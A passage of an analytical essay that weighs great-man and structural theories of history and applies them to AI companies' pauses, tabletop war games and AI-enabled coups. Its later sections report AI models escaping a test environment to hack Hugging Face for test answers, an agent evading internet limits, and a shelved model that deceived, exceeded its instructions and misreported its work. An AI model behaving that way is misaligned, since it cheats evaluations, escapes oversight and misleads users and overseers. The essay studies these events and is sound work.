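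Even an unconstrained leader may have little effect, however. Jones and Olken found no effect of leaders in the poorest countries, and suggested that a weak state gives its ruler little means of changing anything. In Tolstoy's image of power as a cone, a ruler with no working administration is at the top, but the people below don't carry out his orders.

### Filtration theory

In *Indispensable* (2012), the political scientist Gautam Mukunda offered another reason why some leaders matter more than others. James had treated exceptional people as accidents that a society accepts or rejects, and Mukunda considered how strictly it screens them. A politician who rises through a party over thirty years has to satisfy many colleagues, who at each stage pass over people who seem too odd or risky. Those who remain near the top, whom Mukunda calls "filtered" leaders, are so similar that it hardly matters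 which of them wins.

Unfiltered leaders reach the top quickly, for instance through inheritance, fame or a sudden crisis, before insiders have had much chance to judge them. Because nobody has screened out the unusual candidates, unfiltered leaders should include both the best and the worst. Mukunda sorted American presidents by how long they had spent in senior posts and compared them with historians' rankings. The unfiltered presidents tended to be nearer the top or bottom of the rankings. His favourite example of a successful unfiltered president was Abraham Lincoln, whose only national office before the presidency had been a single term in the House of Representatives.

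The rankings still have a selection problem, because a crisis can both let an outsider into office and give whoever wins an unusual opportunity to do great good or harm. Lincoln took office as the country was breaking apart, and historians might hardly remember him if he had governed in the quiet 1880s.

Filtration and constraints could produce the same statistics because both reduce the effect of replacing a leader. Constraints limit how much any leader can do, and filtration makes successive leaders more alike. Jones and Olken point out that their test would detect no effect if successive leaders were very alike, even if each had great influence. Berry and Fowler similarly suggest that democracies and large companies may select leaders so well that they all perform about equally.

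The English monarchs help to separate the two explanations. Parliament did not screen heirs to the throne the way a party screens its candidates, yet monarchs' ability stopped mattering, so constraints alone seem able to make differences between leaders matter less. It is less certain that filtration alone could, because a selection process can make leaders alike only in the qualities it tests. Thirty years in politics may show who can win votes and keep a coalition together without showing who would abuse a power that no politician has had before.

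### Company heads and presidents in the scenarios

Berry and Fowler's results for chief executives may be weak evidence that the head of an AI company is easy to replace, because the study measured ordinary financial results and most large companies answer to boards, shareholders and established regulators. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's chief executive and a few colleagues know things about Agent-4 that outsiders do not, and have weeks to act. The founder of a young company may also be unfiltered in Mukunda's sense, because nobody had to choose him for a post he created himself. How far this applies to a real company depends on who can overrule or dismiss its head.

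Presidents of the United States usually face more screening than founders do, and Congress, courts and elections constrain them. The studies imply that replacing one president with another would make little difference to economic growth. They provide less evidence about decisions a president can make alone or in secret. In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, for example, a different president might well have refused to use emergency powers on OpenBrain's behalf.

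On this evidence, leaders' character should matter most in the part of *AI 2027* where the committee controls an obedient superintelligence and no longer needs much cooperation from anyone else. But all the autocrats in these studies needed soldiers and officials to govern, so the estimates cannot show how much more character would matter in leaders who did not need them.

Growth is also a poor guide to catastrophes. It results from many decisions over many years, and a later leader can often repair the damage an earlier one did. China's economy grew by 1.7% a year under Mao and by 5.9% a year after his death. A takeover or a nuclear war might follow from a single decision and leave nobody able to correct it.

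Leaders' effects on rare events are hard to detect with the same methods, as Jones and Olken acknowledge about wars. Five years after each of 57 deaths gives 285 years of observation. A disaster with a 1% chance each year would happen about three times in that period. If the new leaders doubled the risk, it would happen about six times, and the difference could easily be due to chance. Yet doubling the risk would raise the chance of disaster over ten years from about 10% to 18%. A study of this size could miss a difference this large in how dangerous leaders are.

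The effects of good and bad leaders also cancel out in an average growth rate, but they may not when any one of several people can cause a disaster. Suppose five companies could each release a dangerous AI system, and each chief executive has an independent 90% chance of holding back. The chance that all five hold back is 59%. Replacing one of them with someone certain to hold back raises it to 66%, but replacing one with someone who holds back only half the time lowers it to 33%. A rule that bound all five would do more than one exceptionally careful chief executive. If competition pushes them all in the same direction, their decisions are not independent, and replacing one careless chief executive with a careful one may achieve even less.

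## What replayed crises and strategy games show

Wars and takeovers are too rare for the statistical methods that work on economic growth, and any particular crisis happens only once. Weather forecasters face the same problem with each day's weather, so they run a computer model dozens of times from slightly different starting points. They can be fairly confident of rain if nearly every run produces it, but if the runs disagree, the weather is sensitive to details that nobody has measured. Researchers have tried something similar with people, by asking experts to imagine a past crisis going differently or by having players act out a crisis many times.

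### Experts on the Cuban missile crisis

In October 1962 American spy planes photographed Soviet missile sites in Cuba. President Kennedy ordered a naval blockade, and the crisis ended after thirteen days when the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to withdraw the missiles. In *Poking Counterfactual Holes in Covering Laws*, Tetlock and Lebow (2001) asked professional observers of world politics how close the crisis had come to war. Philip Tetlock is a psychologist who studies expert judgement, and Lebow later wrote the book about the Archduke's survival.

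The experts estimated when a peaceful ending had become inevitable and how likely it had been on each day before that. They also estimated when every more violent ending had become impossible and how likely those endings had been on each earlier day. The two probabilities for any given day should add up to 100%, because the crisis had to end one way or the other. Some experts also divided the violent endings into narrower kinds, such as fighting that stayed in the Caribbean and fighting that spread, or wars with and without nuclear weapons. This raised the total probability they gave to violent endings, and their answers added up to more than 100%.

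An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose an expert gives peace a 70% chance and war a 30% chance. Tetlock then asks how likely each of four events was to be the worst thing that happened: a clash at sea, an air strike on the missile sites, an invasion of Cuba or a nuclear exchange. The expert says 15%, 15%, 10% and 5%. Each answer sounds reasonable, but they add up to 45%, which makes 115% with the 70% for peace. If the expert scales everything down to total 100%, the chance of war rises from 30% to 39%, although he has learned nothing new about Cuba. Thinking about an air strike in detail brings to mind reasons one might have happened, and the reasons for other outcomes get less attention.

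Hindsight has the opposite effect. In the middle of the crisis, the same expert might have put the chance of peace at 60%. Once he knows that it ended peacefully, Kennedy's caution seems more important and the generals' impatience less so, and he may say that peace had been 85% likely all along. Historians will therefore tend to underestimate how easily events could have gone differently if they ignore counterfactuals, and to overestimate it if they spend years imagining alternatives.

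Readers of *AI 2027* risk only the second error, because hindsight doesn't apply to future events. The scenario describes both of its endings in great detail, which makes each easier to believe. Someone who thought beforehand that a company in OpenBrain's position would almost certainly carry on may finish reading thinking that the vote was equally likely to go either way.

Tetlock and Lebow also found that experts who were strongly committed to a general law of politics, and who liked questions to be settled, were more likely to deny that history could easily have gone another way. An expert with good evidence that nuclear deterrence works has a reason to think war was unlikely in the 1962 Cuban missile crisis, so this denial is not necessarily a bias. But preferring settled questions is not evidence about the crisis, so at least part of the disagreement probably comes from the experts'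 temperaments.

Many of the experts nevertheless surprised themselves when they worked through a particular what-if. Tetlock and Lebow recommend asking about an event in both forms and adjusting the answers until they are consistent. This would remove the contradiction in the example above but would not show whether the right figure for war was 30% or 39%.

### A papal election in Chicago

Ada Palmer, a historian and novelist at the University of Chicago, has her students replay the papal election of 1492. According to UChicago News' *Donning Renaissance costumes, students re-enact 1492 papal elections*, the game takes two weeks of a ten-week course, and the students play it in costume in the university's chapel. Their roles include powerful cardinals, minor cardinals with debts, and the kings and queens of Europe, who sit in a locked basement room and text secret orders to their agents.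 A few students play functionaries who count the votes, guard the door or serve the food.

Palmer gives every student a description of a character's aims, friends and enemies, along with cards for money, armies, artists and marriageable nieces. She moved some people and disputes to a different time, so students who know what really happened cannot repeat it. After the election, the students fight a war.

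Palmer had run the game four times when she described the results in *On Progress and Historical Change*, an essay on her blog, Ex Urbe. The same few powerful cardinals were the leading candidates each time. Usually one of them won, narrowly, against an outsider whose coalition nobody had foreseen. War always followed, but a different one each time. France sometimes invaded Spain, and sometimes joined Spain against the Holy Roman Empire. One year the players negotiated a continent-wide peace treaty, with marriages that might have united the four great crowns, but then somebody assassinated a crown prince.

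The winner needed fourteen votes, and a different group of fourteen supplied them each time. The makeup of that group determined whose home city the new pope favoured and whose he attacked. Palmer had never seen a pope elected without help from at least one of the functionaries, who had no vote but could pass on a rumour at the right moment.

Palmer concluded that large forces had made a bad pope and a war unavoidable, while individuals determined what kind of war it was and who suffered. William James took much the same view of Italian and German unification. In one of the games, six cities formed a secret alliance against a Borgia pope. One of them burned, but the other five survived and Borgia never became master of Italy. The rebels achieved part of what they wanted, so they had some power. But Palmer does not think anyone controlled events. In an interview quoted by the newsletter The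 Sword and the Sandwich, she says that even the most powerful people cannot control things well enough to get the outcome they want.

The novelist Cory Doctorow draws a stronger conclusion from the game. In Pluralistic's *Against the great forces of history*, he writes that there are four candidates every year, two always the same and two always different, and argues that people can steer history. He adds that the great forces are only the results of what earlier people did. This is Herbert Spencer's argument in reverse, and it has the same weakness. Even if past human actions created France's army and Venice's debts, a cardinal in 1492 still has to accept them as they are.

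Four runs are also too few to prove that war was close to certain, even within the game. If the chance of war were only one in two, all four runs would still end in war about one time in sixteen. And Palmer chose how rich and well connected each cardinal was at the start. If the strongest cardinals keep coming out on top, this mainly confirms that the advantages she gave them were large enough to survive the students' scheming.

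### Games about AI

About 25 tabletop exercises informed *AI 2027*, and the series has continued since. AI Futures Project's *About Us* reports more than 30 in total, usually with eight to 14 people playing for four hours. The game begins in the scenario's April 2027, when an American company has just built an AI that writes code better than any human, and China has stolen a copy. The designers start there because they think it is the last point at which their forecast is anywhere near robust. After that, they expect governments to consider extreme measures.

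Cyberattacks happen in every game, and most games end with somebody building a superintelligence. Other events vary. In some games, governments pay little attention and the leading company gains most of the power. China sometimes invades Taiwan, and a few games have ended in a third world war. Whether the AI does what humans intend also varies from game to game.

Thirty runs are better evidence than four. If each game had only a 90% chance of including cyberattacks, all 30 would include them less than one time in twenty. But this calculation assumes the games are independent, and they share designers, a starting position and many assumptions.

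Two later games in the series come close to an experiment. In one, the player in charge of the American government was unusually competent and alarmed about AI, as in *AI 2040: Plan A*, and led an international pause. By one participant's account, the humans won easily. In the other, China's leaders had these qualities, the other human players acted as people expected their real counterparts to, and the AIs won easily. China had little to offer an American side that was ahead and unwilling to stop, and it could not persuade Brazil to support its proposal because Brazil was afraid to oppose the United States.

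So wise leadership seems to have made a great difference in Washington and very little in Beijing. This suggests that a leader's qualities matter only when the leader is in a position to use them. Plekhanov made a similar point about Louis XV and his cook. But two games with different players cannot establish this. Daniel Kokotajlo thought China could have pushed harder for a deal early on, and the game began only about nine months before superintelligence, which left little time for diplomacy.

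The second game also had its equivalent of Palmer's functionaries. During a power struggle inside an American AI company, it mattered who was physically at the computers and could write the system prompt, the standing instructions an AI receives before it starts work. The AIs in the game ranked these instructions second only to principles such as human rights, so whoever typed them could have more influence than a higher-ranking executive.

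Intelligence Rising is an older game about the same race. It began in 2018 as a loosely structured exercise and became a more formal game the following year. Teams play the American and Chinese governments and companies such as Alphabet, Microsoft and Baidu, all trying to develop AI that would transform the world. In 2024 its three lead facilitators described what they had learned from 43 games over nearly four years, beginning in September 2020. About half of that period was before the release of ChatGPT, so many of the players were imagining a commercial race that had hardly started.

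The facilitators repeatedly saw racing between teams make the world less stable. Teams often negotiated international agreements but struggled to make them last. Cybersecurity mattered a great deal, because a team that could steal its rival's work did not have to repeat it. The facilitators thought that avoiding catastrophe depended heavily on cooperation between countries with strong reasons to compete. Unexpected crises could also change the course of a game completely. These are the facilitators' impressions, and they probably remember dramatic collapses better than uneventful games.

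In *Infinite Potential*, Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) at RAND, an American policy institute, tested a single crisis more systematically by running the same scenario four times with different groups. The two-hour game was designed for 10 to 16 people, who played senior officials advising the President. In the first round, a huge cyberattack hits the United States and nobody knows who is responsible. In the second, set about a week later, the officials learn that the attackers are AI agents that have escaped human control and are spreading through the world's computers.

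Participants favoured very different responses depending largely on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue AI, and carrying out one response could rule out another. Many also thought an effective response to a rogue AI that had already spread so far might be nearly impossible, and wanted backup systems and a plan in place beforehand. The effect of blame on participants' choices is evidence of sensitivity, since a mistaken intelligence report could have sent the government in the wrong direction. But it gives little support to great-man theory, because the differences came from beliefs about the facts and not from anyone's courage or genius.

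### What the designers put in

The table sets what recurred in each game beside what the designers had decided before anybody sat down to play.

| Game | Decided in advance | Recurred | Varied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Palmer's papal election | Each character's wealth, allies and aims; a war after the vote | The same leading cardinals, and war | The winning coalition, the alliances and which cities burned |
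| AI Futures Project's exercise | A superhuman coder, a stolen copy and a close race | Cyberattacks; usually superintelligence | Government control, war over Taiwan and whether the AI was loyal |
| Intelligence Rising | Rival states and companies seeking the same technology | Racing, and agreements that were hard to keep | Whether teams cooperated, and which crises upset their plans |
| RAND's cyberattack | The attack, its real cause and the officials' roles | A demand for faster attribution and better preparation | The response, depending on whom participants blamed |

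Much of what recurred follows almost directly from what the designers fixed. Teams that start as rivals for a powerful technology will probably race for it. In the game where China had the wise leaders, the person playing the AI drew its goals from a set that included loyal, disloyal and mixed ones. If AIs turn out misaligned in half of such games, that reflects the designers' set, not real training. The variation in endings is somewhat more informative, because it shows that the designers' assumptions do not determine the ending even when everyone starts from the same position.

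The games also cannot independently support *AI 2027*, because Kokotajlo and colleagues drew on early games to write it, and the current version of the game starts from a date in the scenario's story.

Designers also influence the result by deciding which parts exist. Functionaries matter in Palmer's elections partly because she gave those parts to students who wanted something interesting to do. A game with a dozen players may have no part for a junior researcher who might leak a memo, in which case no run can show that such a person matters. In the RAND exercise, nobody plays the President, and Smith and colleagues ask participants to represent the interests of their office without imitating any real holder of it. That is sensible for finding gaps in American planning, but it removes most of the differences in character that Carlyle cared about, so the exercise could hardly have found that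 character was decisive.

The choice of players also limits what the games can show. The AI Futures Project says its past participants include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, congressional staff and journalists. People from these groups have read many of the same forecasts, and those who play China's leaders have probably never worked for the Chinese government. If they all expect China to race, thirty games in which it does may only reflect that shared expectation. RAND tries to reduce this problem by inviting people with varied careers, and Smith and colleagues plan to run a scenario many more times before looking for trends in it.

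Games also tend to give players more control than real leaders have. A player can announce the seizure of a rival's computing power, and if the facilitator agrees, it happens by the next turn. A president who ordered the same thing would face lawsuits, leaks and officials who did not understand the order. Few four-hour games leave time for the confusion that Tolstoy described at Borodino. Players can also gamble more freely than leaders, because they lose nothing if a war goes badly. Both differences make individuals look more powerful than they are, although a short game may also hide the influence that a leader like Lenin gains by wearing down colleagues over months.

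Researchers could better separate the effects of people and conditions by assigning players to roles at random and changing one condition at a time. Suppose they ran 40 games that all reached a vote on slowing down, and gave America a two-year lead in half of them and a two-month lead in the rest. If 14 of the 20 committees with the long lead slowed down, but only five of the 20 with the short lead did, the size of the lead would clearly matter. The committees that went against the majority in their group would show how much the decision still depended on the players, or on luck, under the same conditions. The results would still describe how people behave when they know their decisions have no real consequences.

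## How recent decisions at AI companies look under each theory

Since 2023, OpenAI and Anthropic have faced real versions of the choices in these games, with billions of dollars and many careers at stake. Their decisions are therefore better evidence of how people behave in a race than any game is.

In *The Impact of Personality on Politics* (1967), the American political scientist Fred Greenstein proposed judging such cases by asking whether the outcome would have been different without a person's action, and whether somebody else in the same position would have acted differently. He developed this approach in his book *Personality and Politics* (1969). The two questions can have different answers. Stanislav Petrov, for example, may not have prevented a war, even if his colleagues would have acted differently.

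Greenstein added that the precise question is whether someone's personal characteristics are dispensable, and he suggested imagining how the other available people would have performed. For a company's chief executive, those are the people on the board's short list. He also warned that it is circular to argue that a situation was open to change just because one person changed it. He thought personality matters most in situations that are new, complex or contradictory, and the heads of AI companies work in conditions that are all three.

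Carlyle and Spencer made no forecasts about OpenAI, so any prediction attributed to their theories here is an inference.

### The dismissal of Sam Altman

In 2023 OpenAI's business was controlled by a nonprofit board of six directors, who owed their duty to humanity, not to investors, and could dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman. Great-man theory implies that the company would suffer badly without Altman, or that he would force his way back. A structural historian would expect the board's legal authority to have little effect if investors and employees opposed it, whoever the chief executive was.

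On Friday 17 November four of the directors dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Greg Brockman, the company's president, resigned the same day. By Monday Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI, had offered jobs to both men and to any colleagues who wanted to follow. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to take the Microsoft jobs unless the board resigned and reinstated Altman. One of them was Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, who had voted for the dismissal. By the night of 21 November Altman had an agreement to return, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him were leaving the board.

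Later testimony suggests that the dismissal nearly didn't happen. In October 2025, Sutskever testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that he had thought about removing Altman for at least a year and had written a 52-page memo accusing him of a pattern of lying. He had waited until most of the directors were not obviously friendly with Altman. Three directors had left the board earlier in 2023, for separate reasons. If they had stayed, the four votes against Altman would have been four out of nine, and he would have kept his job.

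The dismissal's lasting effects were nearly the opposite of what the directors wanted. Altman got his job back, and most of the directors who distrusted him lost their seats. Franz von Papen's plan to control Hitler in 1933 backfired in a similar way. Leaders seem to matter more where institutions constrain them less, so the failed attempt probably made Altman's character more important to the company.

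It is harder to say whether another chief executive would have come back. Few bosses could get more than nine in ten of their staff to threaten to resign over a weekend, or have a job offer from Microsoft by Monday, which suggests that Altman himself mattered. But the employees had other reasons to sign. OpenAI was about to let them sell shares at a valuation of around $86 billion, and a collapse would have ended the sale. Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, said in a May 2024 podcast interview that employees had heard of only two possibilities, Altman's immediate return or the destruction of the company, and that some were also afraid of crossing him. Toner had her own conduct to defend, but fear of losing the company would have helped almost any successful chief executive.

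The crisis also supports the view that skilled staff have more power than the people they work for. Brookings' *Researchers United?*, an essay by a venture capitalist who has invested in AI for more than a decade, attributes this to supply and demand. A technologist told the investor that perhaps 100 people in the world knew how to build a state-of-the-art model, and some researchers earn $5 million a year or more. A company that loses such people can't quickly replace them. But the investor accepts that a single employee probably couldn't stop the release of a model, because executives control the training budgets, and when people resign in protest, others take their place, often with similar ideas.

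This is a good account of what happened in 2023. The investor also hopes that staff will use their power to make AI safer, because they may care more about the risks than executives do. But in 2023 they used it to bring back a chief executive over the objections of the directors whose job was to restrain him. They were also prepared to move to Microsoft, which had no nonprofit board above it. They had this power only as a group, since OpenAI could easily have spared any one of the 700. Their joint threat was credible because Microsoft had jobs for all of them.

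Which theory this case supports depends on whether most employees would have stayed if Altman had asked them to. If they would have left anyway, they were reacting to the board's conduct and the threat to their shares, and another reasonably popular chief executive would have come back too. If they would have stayed, Altman himself had the decisive influence. This can't be tested directly, but the employees' private messages might show whether they were more worried about him or about the share sale.

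### Anthropic's pledge and the letter to Washington

Several OpenAI researchers left to found Anthropic in 2021, partly because they disagreed with OpenAI about safety. In September 2023 Anthropic committed to pausing the training of more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind what the models could do. In February 2026 it dropped its commitments to unilateral pauses. Selection by competition would predict this of a company with close rivals. If founders' convictions were decisive, Anthropic should have been the company most likely to keep such a promise.

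In June Anthropic called for a coordinated way to pause AI development worldwide. On 28 July staff of several AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They did not yet ask any company to slow down. Peter Wildeford, who works on AI policy and had talked to many of them, told Nolan that they wanted the ability to pause later rather than a pause now.

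The signatories say that competition prevents any company from slowing down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* compares their position to the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two companies each get a payoff of 3 if both slow down and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each company gets more by racing, whatever the other does, so both race and get 1 instead of 3.

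But a payoff of 4 for racing alone assumes that winning the race is desirable. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. For someone who believes this, racing alone may be worth only 2. Each company then does best to slow down if it expects the other to do so, and the obstacle is mistrust rather than the temptation to race alone. Two chief executives could overcome that obstacle if they trusted each other. Trust is harder to build among five companies, and harder still if some of them are Chinese. But if the leaders mean what they say about the danger, they have more power over the race than they would in a prisoner's dilemma.

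Almost everyone involved can say that somebody else has to act first. The companies point to their rivals and look to the US government to act. In September the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said that the United States could not pause "because the Chinese won't pause". Each of these claims may be true, but the pressure on any one company comes largely from a handful of other companies, so a company that races because of the pressure also adds to it.

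Amodei seems to hold both theories. He warned in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) that commercial incentives can spur a race to the bottom, and wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) that the risks of AI "depend heavily on the choices made by the people who build ...". The two statements are compatible if incentives push everyone in the same direction but leave some room to resist.

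Anthropic's later conduct suggests how much freedom it had to slow down. StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) quotes Amodei's announcement that Anthropic had postponed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text, from November to January. Amodei said the delay would last at least six weeks, to give Anthropic time to improve security and alignment, and that no incident had prompted it. He called the delay very substantial in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. So the claim that no company can slow down alone was too strong, though it is still plausible that none can do so for long.

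Anthropic also decided to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help improve later ones. *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026) notes that Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. The difference could be a rough measure of competitive pressure, since Anthropic is willing to wait four to six times as long if its rivals have to wait too. A sceptic would reply that a long wait is easy to propose while Congress shows no sign of requiring it.

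The sceptic can also point out that a company gives up very little by signing a letter that asks the government to act. Alex Bores, a member of the New York state legislature, accused technology companies of saying one thing in public and paying lobbyists to do the opposite. He pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for compulsory outside audits in Massachusetts and other states. Rivals would presumably have had to accept the same audits, so the fear of being the only company to slow down hardly explains why OpenAI opposed them. That fear might explain some of the opposition if OpenAI thought Chinese companies would escape the audits. But OpenAI has also called for changes to California's AI safety law that would require companies to monitor frontier models for serious incidents during training.

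Investors do not seem to have punished Anthropic for the delay either. According to Parekh, the company's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news. One morning's trading is weak evidence, and investors may have been reacting to other measures Amodei announced in the same essay. Still, a leader who says that investors would never tolerate a slowdown now has to explain this case.

By Greenstein's test, dropping the pledge may have changed nothing so far. The pledge applied only under certain conditions, and Anthropic delayed its training anyway, nine months after dropping the pledge. Its absence would matter in a worse case, where stopping meant losing the lead, because a promise might have strengthened the position of people inside the company who wanted to stop.

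The number of signatories from rival companies suggests that leaders in the same position come to say similar things, so someone else in Amodei's post might have acted as he did. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, describes Amodei as Altman's "arch nemesis", yet on 30 November Altman called for limits on superintelligence only hours after Amodei's essay appeared. This resembles a multiple discovery, but Altman could have been answering Amodei rather than reaching the same position independently.

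It will become clearer whether the leaders are constrained or making excuses when a legislature considers a costly rule that binds all the American companies equally. If Anthropic is ahead at the time and its lobbyists still support a wait of 60 to 90 days, that will be strong evidence that competition held it back. If they try to shorten the wait or add exceptions, competition was at least partly an excuse.

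### OpenAI's pauses and the model it shelved

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to steal the answers to the test they were taking. OpenAI stopped some work immediately. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model earns rewards for doing tasks well, for the latest models OpenAI intended to release. The company's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold when the paper was published.

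A second pause followed on 20 September, after an agent in a training run bypassed OpenAI's internet restrictions and reached a public chatbot. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reports that OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models and blocked them from using tools. According to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked*, the work resumed 11 days later, on 1 October.

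During this pause OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, gave two reasons for the decision. The model showed what OpenAI considered high levels of deception, and it would go beyond what users had asked without checking with them. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) adds that it did worse than the previous model in two evaluations, one of staying within its permissions and one of reporting what it had done.

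The strongest structural claim, that a leading company will never give up an advantage unless its rivals do too, is false. OpenAI gave up an advantage when it stopped without any assurance that Anthropic, its closest rival, would follow. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that Anthropic had said in August that it did not need to slow down. Anthropic's own delay began only in November.

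How much this matters depends on how much OpenAI gave up. The table compares the real slowdowns with OpenBrain's two-month lead in *AI 2027*.

| Slowdown | What stopped | Length | Share of a two-month lead | What prompted it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, summer 2026 | Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | 14 days | 23% | The Hugging Face attack, and signs that a new model was dangerously good at hacking |
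| OpenAI, 20 September to 1 October 2026 | Training, evaluation and tool use for the most capable models | 11 days | 18% | An agent that got round the limits on internet access |
| Anthropic, from November 2026 | Pretraining of the next model | At least 42 days | At least 70% | No incident, according to Amodei |

Neither of OpenAI's pauses would have erased OpenBrain's lead. Anthropic's delay would have used up most of it, or all of it against a rival only one month behind. These are rough comparisons. Researchers can do other useful work while a training run is on hold, which reduces the loss, but many of OpenAI's tasks stayed on hold after the first pause until engineers had moved them to more secure systems. OpenAI also increasingly relies on its models to do research. In September it reported that its AI agents were doing 3.1 days' work for each day its human staff worked (Constantin,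 2026, *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research*). Switching off its best models for 11 days therefore sets the company back more than it would have a few years earlier.

OpenAI also kept releasing products. It released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, about two weeks after describing the first pause. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, notes that two more models, GPT-6 Sol and Luna, came out in the week before the cancellation, when training of the most capable models had already stopped. Another Astra model, GPT-6.2, followed in November. Customers who wanted a better model therefore waited only about a month longer than OpenAI had planned.

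OpenAI's new monitoring may be a greater sacrifice than either pause, because it has no end date. The company estimates that it adds roughly 20% to the computing costs of the work it covers. With a fixed amount of computing power, OpenAI could do only 83% (1/1.2) as much of that work, which over a year means losing about 61 days of it, several times as much as either pause. This assumes that computing power is the main limit, and the added cost varies a good deal between tasks. But if competition selected companies as strictly as the strongest version of the theory claims, a company would avoid a permanent cost even more carefully than a short delay.

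A structural historian can still explain most of this. OpenAI's agents had attacked another company and, according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*, later probed government websites. After that, any company would have reason to fear lawsuits and regulators. The US government had already made Anthropic suspend two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and had delayed the full release of one of OpenAI's. GPT-6.1 Astra's faults were also commercial problems, since few businesses want an agent that exceeds its instructions and misreports what it has done. Competition can therefore favour caution when a model's dangerous faults also put off customers. It gives much less protection against dangerous faults that customers don't mind.

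OpenAI may also have been short of computing power. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reported on 11 September that demand for the Astra model had led the company to stop accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan. A shortage would have left it with less to gain from launching another popular model in October.

The case for individual influence rests on people inside OpenAI. On 6 September Pachocki wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. Jain's team applied a standard that ruled out a model that others at the company had been preparing to launch. A head of safety who cared less, or whom Altman ignored, might have asked for a few more weeks of training and a warning label, which is similar to what OpenBrain's chief executive proposes in *AI 2027*.

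Employees below the leadership probably mattered too. Siddiqui reports that Altman raised the idea of a joint pause with rival companies at a staff meeting, after several employees had resigned and former researchers' warnings had spread widely online. This fits the hopes expressed in the Brookings essay better than the events of 2023 do. It also suggests that protests and resignations can influence a company even if its chief executive stays, although Altman also had the Hugging Face attack to worry about.

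Chance probably had more effect on when training paused than on whether it paused. The agent escaped in September because OpenAI's internet restrictions had a particular flaw. If its engineers had found the flaw first, training might have continued through the autumn, and if a similar agent had escaped at Anthropic, Anthropic might have been the company to pause. But OpenAI had several incidents within about three months, and if incidents come that often, one of them was likely to interrupt training before long.

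Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic cannot show how much their leaders' characters mattered, because the companies' circumstances differed. In August OpenAI had just suffered a serious incident of its own making, so it had reasons to stop that Anthropic lacked. Anthropic's delay in November is better evidence of choice, since Amodei says that no incident prompted it. But OpenAI had paused twice by then, which made it safer for a rival to do the same. OpenAI's leaders may have set an example, or pressure from a worried public and worried officials may have influenced both companies.

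The most useful thing to know about the shelved model would be what happened inside OpenAI before the announcement. If everyone with authority agreed that GPT-6.1 Astra was unfit to sell, almost any group of executives would have shelved it. If some of them wanted to launch it and Jain, Pachocki or Altman overruled them, it mattered who held the senior posts.

The pauses have not yet faced a harder test. A rival could release a clearly better model while OpenAI's training is on hold, at a time when OpenAI has had no recent incident that would make resuming embarrassing. A structural historian would expect OpenAI to restart within days. If it waited for months and kept most of its customers and researchers, that would show that competition leaves AI companies far more freedom than their leaders have said.

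## Whether superhuman AI would free leaders from social constraint

OpenAI's employees were able to help force its board to give way in 2023 by threatening to quit, because the company could not build its models without them. If AI systems had been doing the research, that threat would have been much weaker. Nearly all the evidence about past leaders comes from leaders who needed the cooperation of people who could refuse, which is the best reason to doubt that it will apply to a world with superhuman AI.

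### What rulers have needed other people for

On 13 March 1920 rebel troops occupied Berlin and installed Wolfgang Kapp, a right-wing official, as head of the German government. The elected ministers fled. Kapp had enough soldiers, but he gave up after four days because the trade unions called a general strike, most senior civil servants ignored his orders and the central bank would not give him money.

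Anyone seizing power has needed many people to cooperate, or at least to keep working. *AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that advanced AI could remove this need. If AI could do the work of soldiers, officials and engineers, a small group might seize power without them. The danger is greatest if the systems are loyal to particular people, openly or secretly, or if a few people have exclusive access to the most capable ones.

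An illegal order is more likely to fail when more people must carry it out. Suppose it succeeds only if 100 people all obey, and each has an independent 97% chance of obeying. The order then has less than a 5% chance of success. If machines do most of the work and only ten people have to obey, the chance rises to 74%. Real people do not decide independently, because a soldier who sees others obeying is more likely to obey too, so needing many people offers less protection than this calculation suggests.

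Copies of a single AI model would be even less independent, because their shared training would tend to make them obey or refuse together. An army of them might offer no more protection than one soldier's conscience. But this uniformity could also protect the public if developers reliably trained the model to refuse to help with a coup, since a plotter could not look for a more willing copy.

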